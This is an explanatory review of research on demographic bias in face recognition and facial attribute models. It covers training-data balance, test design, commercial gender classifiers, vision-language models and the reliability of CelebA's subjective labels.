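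Training on the mixture of African and Caucasian faces gave better results for all four groups, including Asians and Indians, than training on equal shares of each group. The Asian and Indian pictures may have been unsuitable for training, in which case leaving them out would help every group, whatever the race of the people who replaced them. The results therefore don't show that developers should train mainly on African faces.

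The networks were also very weak by current standards. Most of the accuracies in the table are between 65% and 85% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Models trained on WebFace12M, which has more than 100 times as many images, average 98.9%. A network trained on only 90,000 images has probably not learned much about any group, so a slightly more useful set of pictures can change its results considerably. The ranking of the mixtures may therefore be quite different in a large model.

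There is better evidence for the more general finding that equal shares of each group in the training data do not guarantee equal results. Kolla and Savadamuthu reached the same conclusion after training on 16 mixtures of groups.

Gwilliam and colleagues also found that the number of images per person matters, not just the number of people. They started with 2,500 people from each group and 10 images of each person. They then added 12,500 images to one group, either as five more images of each existing person or as 10 images of each of 1,250 new people. Adding images of existing people nearly always improved accuracy more. The benefits also spread to other groups. Extra images of Caucasians improved accuracy for Africans almost exactly as much as for Caucasians.

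### Large skewed datasets and small balanced ones

In current models, the size of a dataset can matter more than its balance. Bultygov and colleagues compared nine published results for models trained on BUPT-Balancedface with four models trained on much larger, unbalanced datasets (Glint360K, WebFace4M or WebFace12M).

| RFW results | Balanced dataset (9 models) | Large skewed datasets (4 models) |
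|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 94.7% to 96.8% | 97.6% to 98.9% |
| Standard deviation between groups | 0.49 to 0.94 | 0.34 to 0.67 |
| Error rate of the worst group divided by that of the best | 1.4 to 1.9 | 2.3 to 4.2 |

By standard deviation, the usual measure, the accuracy of the models trained on skewed data was about as equal across groups as that of the others, or slightly more so. Bultygov and colleagues conclude that demographic balance may not be necessary. But the standard deviation tends to shrink as every group's accuracy approaches 100%. The last row, calculated from the same accuracies, shows that the large models' remaining errors were spread less equally across groups.

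The models in this comparison also differ in more than their training data. They have between 34 and 100 layers and were trained with different loss functions. Many of those trained on balanced data also used methods to reduce bias, so the effect of the data alone could be larger or smaller than the table suggests.

A model trained on a large skewed dataset can do well because the dataset may contain more people from a minority than a small balanced one. WebFace4M has about 206,000 people. If it had the same composition as MS-Celeb-1M, it would include about 30,000 Africans and 14,000 Asians, compared with 7,000 of each in BUPT-Balancedface. It would have only about 5,400 Indians, but recognition of Indian faces would also benefit from what the network learned from everyone else.

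False match rates differ between groups much more than accuracy does. With one threshold for everyone, the same large models still wrongly matched African, Asian and Indian pairs about five to nine times as often as Caucasian pairs. A possible explanation is that accuracy depends mainly on how many examples a group has, while unequal false match rates depend on how well the network separates one group's faces compared with another's. If so, adding people to every group would improve accuracy but might not reduce the ratio between the groups' false match rates.

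*Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) gave an earlier counterexample to the need for racially balanced training data. It tested a network trained on VGGFace2, which is 74% Caucasian and 16% African. The network separated same-person from different-person scores at least as well for African Americans as for Caucasians. But this measure of separation, like accuracy with a separate threshold for each group, does not show whether the groups have different false match rates at a shared threshold.

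Linghu and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training the same 50-layer network with the same settings on BUPT-Balancedface and BUPT-Globalface. Globalface is larger, and its racial mix follows that of the world's population, so it is unbalanced but has a much smaller share of Caucasian faces than most celebrity datasets. They measured inequality with a Gini coefficient scaled from 0 to 1.

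On BFW, balanced training seems to have helped with false matches but not with false non-matches. The coefficient for false matches was 0.44 after balanced training and 0.82 after unbalanced training, while the coefficient for false non-matches was 0.20 after balanced training and 0.13 after unbalanced training. On RFW, the coefficient for false matches was 0.64 in both cases, but that result is probably based on only about 11 false matches.

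### Network design

The network's design could also affect bias. According to Bultygov and colleagues, Dooley and colleagues investigated which design choices lead to bias and used an automated search to find fairer networks. If two networks learn from the same photographs and one is fairer, the photographs cannot be the only cause of the other's bias. The data could still contribute, because the fairer network may be less affected by a shortage of examples.

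The effect of network depth varies between tests. When Linghu and colleagues doubled their network's depth, their coefficient for false matches on BFW rose from 0.44 to 0.64, about half the change they found between their two datasets. In Bultygov and colleagues' tests on RFW, doubling the depth of an AdaFace model hardly changed the ratios between groups.

Gwilliam and colleagues compared four training methods that all used the same 50-layer network. After training on African faces, the most accurate method scored 12 percentage points higher on African test faces than the least accurate. Replacing the African training faces with Asian ones lowered accuracy on African test faces by 18 to 27 points, depending on the method. The training faces therefore mattered more than the method, though this may not hold for networks with a different structure.

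Geradts's results on artificial faces also make network design an unlikely explanation for the general pattern. The eight systems included two quite different designs, convolutional networks and transformers, yet ranked the ancestry groups in much the same order. On video, the rank correlations between systems were 0.83 to 0.88, where 1 means an identical order. Design may affect how large the inequality is, but something the systems share probably determines which groups do worst. That could be their training data, since most learned from overlapping celebrity datasets, or the test images.

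### Photographs and facial hair

Poor photographs in the test set can make some groups harder to recognise, whatever the network has learned. The network can also learn less about those groups if its training photographs of them are poor. That is a fault in the training data, but adding more people would not fix it unless their pictures were better.

Test sets with equal numbers of people from each group can still be unbalanced on other factors known to affect accuracy, as Wu and Bowyer showed for test sets described as balanced. But when Geradts corrected statistically for image quality, age, gender and appearance, most of the effect of ancestry on scores for pairs of different people remained. Geradts also took image quality into account when converting scores into likelihood ratios, which made one system's ratios much more reliable on video but did not change the differences between groups.

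The faces in Geradts's tests were artificial, and the image generator made some groups look more alike than others, so part of the ancestry effect that remains after his correction may come from the generator rather than the recognition systems. The correction does suggest that image quality was not the main explanation for the effect in his tests, but it does not suggest that the training data were.

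Image quality can also affect overall accuracy without explaining the difference between groups. All four algorithms tested in *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* were more accurate on both African American and Caucasian faces when researchers used only photographs that met the international passport standard.

Facial hair is another possible cause. *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced through balancing the training data?* (2024) varied how many training images showed facial hair while keeping the same people. Even with a perfectly balanced training set, facial hair significantly affected accuracy for both African Americans and Caucasians. If men in one group more often have similar beards or shave between photographs, a test could show a racial difference that partly reflects grooming, though this could not explain much of the inequality among women.

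### The choice of test pairs

RFW's standard test may exaggerate some differences because Wang and colleagues used similarity scores to choose its difficult pairs. If faces in one group score as more similar to each other than faces in other groups do, the pairs of strangers chosen for that group will be more alike, and its test will be harder. This may also have affected the results of the single-group networks, which would help explain why accuracy remained highest for Caucasians when each group had its own network.

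The retraining experiment could overstate the benefit of balanced data if the network that supplied the similarity scores had learned mostly from Caucasian faces. The difficult pairs would then include many of that network's own mistakes on other groups. Another network trained on similar data would tend to repeat those mistakes, while one trained on balanced data might avoid them.

A group's measured accuracy can change considerably depending on which pairs of different people are used in the test. In *Demographic Effects on Estimates of Automatic Face Recognition Performance*, Phillips, O'Toole and colleagues (2012) found that accuracy estimates differed substantially when they varied the race of the people in these pairs. For example, a test that compares Asian faces mainly with Caucasian ones would probably produce few false matches and hide any difficulty in telling Asian faces apart.

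But difficult pairs cannot explain all of the inequality. Bultygov and colleagues found large differences in false match rates even when they did not select difficult pairs.

### How much of the difference the data explain

The retraining experiment by Wang and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much the training data contributes to the gaps in accuracy. The table shows the ratio of each group's error rate to that of Caucasians, before and after balancing the training data. An improvement that reduced every group's errors by the same proportion would not change these ratios.

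| Group | Errors relative to Caucasians, CASIA-WebFace | Errors relative to Caucasians, Equalizedface | Share of the excess removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.55 | 47% |
| African | 1.92 | 1.48 | 47% |
| Indian | 1.53 | 1.15 | 71% |

On this evidence, the unequal shares in CASIA-WebFace explain about half of the excess errors for Asians and Africans and about 70% for Indians. The estimate could be too high if the new photographs of non-Caucasians resembled RFW's more closely than the old ones did, or if the choice of test pairs favoured the balanced network. It could also understate the total effect of flaws in the training data, because a dataset with equal numbers of people from each group can still have worse photographs of some groups.

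These percentages apply to one 34-layer network, tested on difficult pairs with a separate threshold for each group. For false matches at a shared threshold, the evidence is too contradictory to give a percentage. Kolla and Savadamuthu found that groups had similar thresholds after balanced training, which would mean that the skew explained most of the inequality. But Bultygov and colleagues trained on the same dataset and still found unequal false match rates, which suggests that the skew did not explain most of it.

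## How do attribute models trained on celebrities fare on other faces?

A gender classifier trained on CelebA labelled 97% of CelebA's test pictures correctly, but only 87% of faces from tweets, news photographs and protests. It did slightly worse on people who are not white, but most of the drop occurred for white people too. These results come from a 2019 experiment by Kärkkäinen and Joo, who compared their FairFace dataset with three older ones.

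### The FairFace experiment

Kärkkäinen and Joo trained the same 34-layer network separately on CelebA, LFWA+, UTKFace and FairFace. LFWA+ is a version of LFW with attribute labels, and UTKFace combines web pictures with two older collections, one of them of celebrities. FairFace consists mostly of Flickr snapshots and is balanced across seven racial groups. They also trained two networks on smaller samples of FairFace to check whether differences in dataset size could explain the results.

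The networks were tested on three new sets of pictures: 5,000 faces from tweets sent in France, Iraq, the Philippines and Venezuela, 8,000 from photographs posted by 500 news outlets, and 8,000 from a collection of protest and crowd scenes. Online workers labelled each face by gender, race and age. The table shows how often each network's gender label matched the workers', averaged over the three sets.

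| Training data | Images | Women | Men | White | Non-white | Ages 0–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | about 200,000 | 94.7% | 82.9% | 88.4% | 85.3% | 53.0% |
| LFWA+ | about 13,000 | 62.0% | 94.3% | 85.0% | 81.5% | 63.0% |
| UTKFace | about 20,000 | 84.3% | 93.1% | 91.0% | 88.7% | 65.4% |
| FairFace | about 108,000 | 95.0% | 95.9% | 96.2% | 95.1% | 83.3% |
| FairFace sample | 18,000 | 93.0% | 94.6% | 94.6% | 93.4% | 80.3% |
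| FairFace sample | 9,000 | 92.1% | 92.7% | 92.9% | 92.1% | 76.0% |

The CelebA network was 3.1 percentage points less accurate on non-white faces than on white ones, compared with a gap of 1.1 points for the full FairFace network. The CelebA network's gap between women and men was larger, at almost 12 points, and its accuracy on children under 10 was little better than chance.

### A lean towards "female"

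The averages for white and non-white faces hide much larger differences between men and women of the same race. The next table gives the results for each combination of race and gender. The results are the same in the 2019 preprint and the version Kärkkäinen and Joo published in 2021.

| Group | CelebA network, men | CelebA network, women | FairFace network, men | FairFace network, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
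| White | 82.9% | 95.8% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| Black | 81.9% | 91.9% | 95.8% | 91.7% |
| East Asian | 65.3% | 93.9% | 87.3% | 93.9% |
| Southeast Asian | 76.8% | 92.3% | 90.9% | 90.6% |
| Latino | 84.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 96.0% |
| Indian | 86.6% | 85.6% | 96.6% | 94.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 92.4% | 87.4% | 99.1% | 94.6% |

The CelebA network labelled about one in three East Asian men and about one in six white men as women. It rarely labelled women as men, except Indian and Middle Eastern women. It was as accurate as the FairFace network, or slightly more accurate, on white, Black, East Asian and Southeast Asian women. The FairFace network's advantage for these four groups came almost entirely from its better accuracy on men.

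Kärkkäinen and Joo contradict themselves about the gender bias of the network trained on CelebA. In one passage they write that it leans towards "female", because CelebA has more pictures of women. In another they write that every network except FairFace's had a strong bias towards "male". Their figures support the second claim for LFWA+ and UTKFace, but show a bias towards "female" for CelebA.

The number of women in CelebA probably isn't the whole explanation. The larger gender group makes up 58% of its training images, according to Ryu and colleagues. A majority that small should tip only borderline cases towards "female", so a great many men's faces must have been borderline for the network. It may have learned to identify men by features common among male celebrities, such as a beard or a strong jaw in good lighting, and to label everyone else female. That would also fit the poor result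 for children, but it is a guess, because Kärkkäinen and Joo did not test which features the networks used.

LFWA+ shows that a mostly white dataset of famous people can also produce the opposite bias. Dong and colleagues cite an estimate that men make up 77.5% of LFW, and the network trained on LFWA+ labelled 57% of Black women as men. Which people an attribute model mislabels therefore depends on how race and gender combine in the training data, not just on the share of white faces.

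Averaging each group's accuracy for men and women helps separate the two effects, because it cancels out most of a general lean towards either label. By this measure, the CelebA network's error rate was 10.7% for white people and 20.4% for East Asians. Its error rates for Latino and Middle Eastern people were slightly lower than for white people. The FairFace network's error rate was 4.0% for white people and 9.4% for East Asians. Training on FairFace more than halved the error rate for both groups, but the rate for East Asians was still about twice that for white people.

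The averages for all faces also put the CelebA network at a disadvantage, because about two-thirds of the test faces were men's, judging by the accuracies for women, men and everyone together. A network that tends to label faces "female" therefore loses more accuracy than one that tends to label them "male". Overall accuracy was 87.0% for the CelebA network and 90.4% for the UTKFace network, but both networks would score about 89% if women and men counted equally.

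### Race or the kind of photograph?

The network trained on 9,000 FairFace images beat the CelebA network, which had over 20 times as many, by 5.6 points overall, so the number of pictures cannot explain FairFace's advantage. It also did better on white faces, by 4.5 points, although a racially balanced sample of 9,000 contains only about 1,300 of them and CelebA has more than 100,000. Since the CelebA network did badly on white faces too, the shortage of non-white faces can't be the main reason for its poor results.

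Another of Kärkkäinen and Joo's tests supports the same conclusion. The CelebA network scored 97.1% on CelebA, but on FairFace's pictures it scored 81.2% for white people and 78.1% for everyone else. The drop from celebrities to ordinary white people was 16 points, compared with three points from white to non-white people. On UTKFace it was slightly more accurate on non-white faces (88.6%) than on white ones (88.0%). The FairFace network scored 98.1% on CelebA, higher than the network trained on CelebA itself.

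The professional look of celebrity pictures could be responsible. FairFace, by contrast, includes faces as small as 50 pixels across, photographed from many angles. Age probably matters too, since few people are famous as small children. If the non-white faces in the test sets included more children than the white ones, age could explain part of the racial gap.

The effect of photographic style is harder to assess. The CelebA network did best on news photographs, which resemble publicity portraits more than tweeted photographs do. Its error rate was 10.1% on news photographs and 17.1% on tweeted ones. But the FairFace network's error rate was also lower on news photographs, at 2.7% compared with 6.0%, a larger drop in proportion, so news photographs may be easier to classify.

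Training one network on 9,000 white faces from FairFace and another on 9,000 faces from all seven groups would help separate the effect of race from the effects of style and age. Kärkkäinen and Joo did not report such a test. Their results are strong evidence that celebrity pictures are poor training data for a gender classifier meant for the general public, but much weaker evidence that race is the reason.

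### Measuring the disparity

Kärkkäinen and Joo summarise the inequality between the 14 combinations of race and gender in one number:

ε = log₁₀ (highest accuracy / lowest accuracy)

ε is the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest group accuracies, so it is zero when all groups have the same accuracy. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but base 10 reproduces its results. For the CelebA network, accuracy was highest for white women (95.8%) and lowest for East Asian men (65.3%), a ratio of 1.467 and an ε of 0.166. For the FairFace network, accuracy was highest for Middle Eastern men (99.1%) and again lowest for East Asian men (87.3%), a ratio of 1.135 and an ε of 0.055. ε was 0.127 for the UTKFace network and 0.359 for the LFWA+ network.

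This measure compares only the best and worst groups, ignoring the 12 in between, and its result depends on whether one uses accuracy or error rates. The CelebA network's error rate was 34.7% for its worst group and 4.2% for its best, a ratio of about 8, while the FairFace network's rates were 12.7% and 0.9%, a ratio of about 14. The FairFace network is therefore less equal when measured by the ratio of error rates. The same happened with recognition models trained on large datasets. But the FairFace network is clearly better for an East Asian man, because it is wrong about one time in eight instead of one time in three.

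### Adding race to the model

Ryu and colleagues tried to improve attribute labels without changing the attribute dataset. They reasoned that facial features such as lips and noses vary between racial groups, so a model that has learned those differences should label those features better. They took a face recognition network, trained an extra layer to distinguish four racial groups, and froze it. They then fed its features into a second model, InclusiveFaceNet, which learned CelebA's 40 attributes and does not output race.

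The race features improved accuracy on 13 of the 40 attributes and reduced it on five. Most of the published gains are about 0.1 percentage points, which is about 20 of the nearly 20,000 test pictures. Accuracy for "black hair", for example, rose from 89.7% to 89.8%. The largest gain was 0.9 points, for "big lips" among one gender (from 63.7% to 64.6%), and the largest loss was 0.4 points, for "oval face". Chance differences between training runs could account for many of these changes.

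For CelebA, Ryu and colleagues break down the results by gender but not by race, so the gains may not have gone to the groups that needed them. They do give results by race for smiling on another dataset, Faces of the World, where the largest group gained 0.7 points and the smallest gained nothing. A third group, with 15% of the training pictures, had the highest accuracy before and after, so having fewer pictures did not necessarily mean more errors.

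Much of the improvement on smiling was also unrelated to race. Overall accuracy rose from 90.57% to 90.96% with race features, but a model with an extra layer of the same size and no race features reached 90.80%. The race features therefore added 0.16 points, or about five of the 3,086 test pictures.

### Commercial gender classifiers in 2018 and 2019

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) made unequal error rates in commercial gender classification widely known. It tested classifiers from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii on about 1,000 official portraits of politicians, balanced by gender and skin type. Error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

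The three companies soon released new versions. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. Amazon's service mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's mislabelled 22.5%. The original three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, so none of the three could still have had a rate above about 17% on these portraits.

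A year later, Kärkkäinen and Joo tested four services on 7,476 FairFace pictures of adults, with equal numbers from each group. The accuracies below leave out faces that a service failed to find.

| Service, August 2019 | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Indian women | Faces found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 96.6% | 92.3% | 95.5% | 90.1% | 95.1% | 100% |
| Microsoft | 99.8% | 97.3% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 97.5% | 81.2% |
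| Face++ (Megvii) | 96.8% | 89.3% | 95.6% | 81.0% | 77.3% | 99.3% |
| IBM | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.6% | 76.1% | 81.9% | 99.1% |

IBM's service mislabelled 24% of Black women in this test, which is above the highest error rate it could have had for darker-skinned women in the 2018 retest. Some of IBM's improvement may have applied only to well-lit official portraits. But "Black" and "darker-skinned" are different categories, and IBM may have changed its service again between the two tests. Amazon's service labelled Indian women more accurately than white women, so darker skin did not always mean more errors.

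Microsoft labeled gender most accurately but failed to detect almost a fifth of the faces, and it missed more men than women. If each missed face counts as an error, its accuracy falls from 97.5% to 80.6%. A gender classifier can look fair and accurate because face detection has already removed the pictures that would have been hard to classify.

None of these tests shows what data the services were trained on. Buolamwini and Gebru measured the skin types in two public datasets, IJB-A (79.6% lighter-skinned) and Adience (86.2%), but those were benchmarks rather than the companies' training data. Kärkkäinen and Joo call unbalanced training data the likely cause. IBM and Megvii used MS-Celeb-1M in research, but that does not mean their gender classifiers were trained on it.

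All four services were more accurate on white men than on white women, while the CelebA network was far more accurate on the women. This is weak evidence that the companies did not simply train on CelebA, since one might then expect the opposite pattern, but they could have adjusted the classifiers afterwards. The quick improvement after the first audit shows that much of the inequality was avoidable, but it doesn't show whether the companies added pictures or changed something else.

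### Gender labels since 2025

Researchers still train gender classifiers on CelebA and test them on other datasets. Krishnan (2025) does this with FairFace, UTKFace and DiveFace in *Leveraging Text Guidance for Enhancing Demographic Fairness in Gender Classification*. But many newer systems use vision-language models, which learn from huge numbers of captioned web images, only some of which show celebrities.

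These models now classify gender almost perfectly on famous faces. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) trained simple classifiers on the image features of several models and tested them on AgeDB, a collection of pictures of well-known people. Most of the classifiers were about 99.9% accurate.

Results on ordinary people are less even. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) tested how well versions of CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, identify gender in FairFace's pictures. The AUC, here the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen man and woman in the right order, was 99.8% for white faces and about 95% for Black faces. The model got about one pair in 500 wrong for white people and one in 20 for Black people, although its AUC over all faces was above 98%.

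Some readily available classifiers still do much worse. Dong and colleagues tested one on 2,504 mostly East Asian faces, and it labelled 97.9% of the men but only 48.6% of the women correctly. It was mistaking women for men, while the CelebA network had made the opposite mistake with East Asian faces. The classifier Dong and colleagues tested was trained on 47,000 pictures from Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets. Half of the pictures were of women, which evidently did not prevent a bias towards labelling faces as male. Further training on FairFace raised the accuracy for women to 79.7%, and adding pictures from the same collection as the test raised it to 96.2%, which was then also the accuracy for men.

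In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, Elobaid (2026) tested four models that accept text, images and sound. The pictures came from videos of volunteers, with 120 per group.

| Model | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.2% | 99.2% |
| Gemma 3n | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 94.2% | 97.5% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 93.3% | 97.5% |

With groups this small, Gemini's five-point gap amounts to six people. Such results can also change greatly from one set of videos to another. Phi-4's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 48.8%, about chance level, on a second set from seven countries, while the other three models stayed above 94%.

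The amount of background in a picture can matter more than the choice of model. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) tested nine models on the same 1,988 FairFace faces twice, once cropped tightly and once with more background. The results for five of the models follow.

| Model | Women, tight crop | Men, tight crop | Women, loose crop | Men, loose crop |
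|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 94.7% | 91.5% | 98.4% | 95.4% |
| InternVL2.5 | 93.1% | 94.1% | 95.9% | 97.6% |
| LaViDa-Dream | 96.7% | 83.2% | 98.0% | 92.2% |
| LLaDA-V | 73.1% | 94.0% | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| MMaDA | 68.5% | 91.9% | 94.0% | 93.9% |

LLaDA-V labelled more than a quarter of women as men with the tight crop but only 3% with the loose crop, probably because it relied on hair, clothing or other things around the face. If so, it may still mislabel women with short hair or unfamiliar clothes when the whole picture is visible, but Atabuzzaman and Thomas did not test this. They also give gender accuracy only for men and women as a whole, so their results would not show a gap between, say, Black and white women.

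Researchers who study image generators often use gender classifiers to count the men and women in the pictures. They report high accuracy, but usually on easy faces. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested three classifiers on generated pictures of people whose race and gender the prompt specified. The FairFace classifier and CLIP both identified more than 99% of genders correctly, and DeepFace identified 93%. A generator asked for "a group of three Black women" may well draw more stereotypical faces than those in a real crowd. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports 97% accuracy for the FairFace classifier on real faces.

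### Race, age and other labels

The accuracy of current models differs much more between groups when they label race. Atabuzzaman and Thomas asked the same nine models to choose among FairFace's seven categories, where random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. With the loose crop, these were the results for the two most accurate models and the least accurate one.

| Group | InternVL2.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | MMaDA |
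|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian | 91.9% | 87.3% | 31.7% |
| Black | 90.1% | 87.0% | 52.1% |
| White | 79.9% | 84.2% | 35.2% |
| Indian | 70.4% | 76.1% | 24.3% |
| Middle Eastern | 57.8% | 54.2% | 21.1% |
| Latino | 53.5% | 39.1% | 2.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 41.6% | 51.1% | 0% |

White faces were not the most accurately labelled, so the results do not simply follow the pattern expected from training on mostly white celebrities. Some categories are also hard to tell apart regardless of the training data. Kärkkäinen and Joo's own network, which was trained on balanced data, labelled only 25% of Latino and 38% of Southeast Asian faces correctly in their outside tests. These percentages measure agreement with the race annotators perceived in a picture, which may differ from how the person identifies.

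Ambiguous categories do not explain all the errors. LaViDa-Dream labelled 63% of Latino faces as East Asian, while LaViDa-LLaDA most often labelled them Indian or white. The two models share an image encoder and a training procedure but use different language models. The language model can therefore change how a system mislabels faces, even when the training images are the same.

Age estimates differ most in accuracy between young and old people. Elobaid counted an estimate as correct if it was within five years. On the first set of videos, Qwen was right for 60.8% of people aged 18 to 29 but only 8.3% of those over 70. For Gemini, the figures were 55.0% and 40.2%.

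Researchers have published much less about how current models label CelebA's other attributes in different groups. *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (Lu and Zhong, 2024) compared labels from the model LLaVA-NeXT with CelebA's labels on 1,000 pictures. The labels matched on 98.6% of pictures for "male", 97.0% for "eyeglasses", 66.9% for "big lips" and 22.6% for "pale skin". Lu and Zhong did not break these figures down by race or gender, and some of the disagreements may be mistakes in CelebA.

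## What do the attribute labels themselves take for granted?

A model trained on CelebA's "Attractive" label can be equally accurate for every group and still favour one of them, because the label records somebody's opinion. In *Fairness GAN*, Sattigeri, Hoffman and colleagues (2018) trained such a model and compared its results for lighter-skinned and darker-skinned celebrities. Its accuracy was similar for both groups, with predictions that differed from CelebA's labels on 19.7% of the lighter-skinned test images and 18.5% of the darker-skinned ones. But the published error rates imply that it labelled about 52% of the lighter-skinned images attractive and only 32% of the darker-skinned ones. CelebA's own labels were almost as unequal, at about 53% and 35%.

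Accuracy is a sensible test for a label such as "Eyeglasses" because anyone can check the label against the picture. But whether a face is attractive or a nose is big is a matter of opinion, so a model that predicted those labels perfectly would only be reproducing the annotators' views.

### Compared with what?

The CelebA labels "Big Nose", "Big Lips" and "Narrow Eyes" are comparisons, but Liu and colleagues, who created the dataset, did not publish definitions. The annotators may have compared each face with the other celebrities, with people they knew, or with an idea of how a face should look. If they compared it with the typical face in the dataset, which is white, they would have given these labels more often to groups whose features differ on average from white people's.

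The list of attributes is also one-sided. It has "Big Nose" but no "Small Nose", and "Narrow Eyes" but no "Wide Eyes". Whoever wrote the list may have regarded smaller noses and wider eyes as normal. But the list also has "Pale Skin" and no "Dark Skin", which would be surprising if they also regarded white skin as normal.

Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) examined 10,136 CelebA images in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, and about 5% had the label "Pale Skin". IBM classified about 86% of CelebA's faces as lighter-skinned, so "pale" must mean much lighter than the typical light-skinned celebrity. Fabris and colleagues list skin tone among CelebA's sensitive features, but a researcher who used this label to divide people by skin tone would group most white celebrities with Black ones.

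Other people set a very different threshold for pale skin. The model tested by Lu and Zhong disagreed with CelebA about pale skin on 774 of 1,000 images. Two reviewers judged those 774 images and sided with the model on 406 and with CelebA on 368. If about 5% of the 1,000 images also had CelebA's pale-skin label, the reviewers must have considered at least a third of the 1,000 faces pale.

Lighting may affect the pale-skin label too. In *TARA* (2020), Paul, Hadzic and colleagues compared the label with skin lightness measured from the pixels. Faces labelled pale were generally lighter than the others, but the two groups overlapped, possibly because bright lights make many celebrities' skin look lighter than it is. The annotators' background could also matter. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024), ratings of skin tone varied with the race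 of both the rater and the person pictured.

### How consistent the labels are

Wu and colleagues asked two annotators to label the same 1,000 CelebA images independently. The annotators agreed on at least 95% of the images for only 12 of the 40 attributes.

The researchers also found 5,068 pairs of images of the same photograph, sometimes with different brightness or editing. CelebA's labels for the two copies should match. The last column of the table divides the number of contradictions by the number expected if the labels were assigned at random but were just as common as they are now. A value of 0 means the labels are perfectly consistent, and 1 means they are no more consistent than chance.

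| Attribute | Annotators disagreed (of 1,000 images) | CelebA's labels contradict each other (of 5,068 pairs) | Inconsistency of CelebA's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointy Nose | 490 | 860 | 0.425 |
| Narrow Eyes | 394 | 280 | 0.265 |
| Attractive | 377 | 482 | 0.193 |
| Big Nose | 286 | 343 | 0.157 |
| Pale Skin | 237 | 144 | 0.308 |
| Big Lips | 206 | 275 | 0.129 |
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 | 0.022 |

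The two annotators agreed on "Pointy Nose" only about half the time, as they would have by chance. "Pale Skin" is so rare that random labels would have produced only about 468 contradictions, so the small number found does not by itself show that the annotators agreed.

For "Attractive", CelebA's labels contradict each other on 9.5% of the duplicate pairs, while the two annotators disagreed on 37.7% of their images. This may be because a single worker labelled all the pictures of a given celebrity, which would make the labels consistent for each celebrity even if the workers had different standards.

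However, the "Attractive" labels are not arbitrary, since CelebA's annotators and the reviewers evidently shared some taste. The labels from Lu and Zhong's model differed from CelebA's on 409 of 1,000 images, and the reviewers agreed with CelebA's label on 298 of those.

Wu and colleagues then checked the accuracy of the 12 attributes on which their annotators had mostly agreed. For each attribute, they examined at least 500 images with the label and 500 without it, and two people agreed on the correct label. They judged 57% of the "Goatee" labels, 56% of the "Wearing Necklace" labels and 43% of the "Bald" labels to be wrong, compared with 3% of the "Eyeglasses" labels. Some of the "Wearing Necklace" labels may be correct, because the original annotators may have seen a necklace that was outside the cropped picture.

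This audit left out "Attractive", "Big Nose" and the other subjective labels, which have no right answer to check against. Researchers can still look for contradictions. *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images* (Liu and Guo, 2018) found that CelebA's labels for traits that should be stable sometimes differ between pictures of the same person.

### Who applied the labels

The CelebA paper says only that a "professional labeling company" labeled the images. Böhlen, Chandola and Salunkhe (2017), in *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?*, report more details from about a dozen emails with Ziwei Liu, the CelebA paper's first author. The annotators were 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China, and the work took three months.

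Böhlen and colleagues suggest that the annotators worked in great haste, at about 70 images an hour, or almost 50 decisions a minute, but their own figures give a rate of about six images an hour if the annotators divided the images among themselves. Each of the 50 people would then have labelled about 4,000 of the roughly 200,000 images over three months of eight-hour days. The pace would have reached 70 an hour only if about a dozen people had labelled each image.

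Later researchers have often overlooked these emails. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they did not know how the labels were assigned. The emails omit many details, including what instructions the annotators received and how many people judged each face.

Other datasets document their annotators better. For *SCUT-FBP5500* (2018), a set of faces with beauty scores, 60 volunteers aged 18 to 27 rated Asian and Caucasian faces separately. They saw about 10% of the faces twice so the researchers could check whether each person's scores were consistent. *FACET* (2023), a benchmark for testing the fairness of image models, reports that its annotators came from the United States, Colombia, Egypt, Kenya, the Philippines and Taiwan.

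### Youth, make-up and the "Attractive" label

In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, Park and He (2026) examined which other labels occur with "Attractive". They sorted the other 39 attributes into seven bundles, each made up of attributes that tend to occur together. One combines youth, make-up, jewellery and smiling. Another combines the label "Male" with facial hair, grey hair, baldness, a double chin, glasses and neckties. They assigned each of CelebA's 202,599 images to the bundle it matched best and calculated how often women and men in each bundle were labelled attractive.

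| Bundle | Women labelled attractive | Men labelled attractive |
|---|---|---|
| Youth, make-up, jewellery and smiling | 74.7% | 28.4% |
| Ageing, facial hair, weight and formal dress | 5.9% | 9.9% |
| Pale skin | 77.9% | 49.7% |

Women received the label more often than men in six of the seven bundles. But among women, the odds of receiving it were 47 times lower in the ageing bundle than in the youthful one, compared with 3.6 times lower among men. Park and He conclude that the labels are consistent with a double standard, in which women's attractiveness depends more on looking young and feminine.

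The published coefficients imply that the ageing bundle contained only 119 women, seven of whom were labelled attractive. That is too few to show that women in this bundle did worse than men, although chance cannot explain a fall from 75% to 6%. A more serious problem is that men and women may be in the bundle for different reasons, such as a beard and tie for a man, or glasses and a double chin for a woman. Park and He acknowledge that people in the same bundle can look quite different, so the comparison does not prove that annotators judged similar men and women differently.

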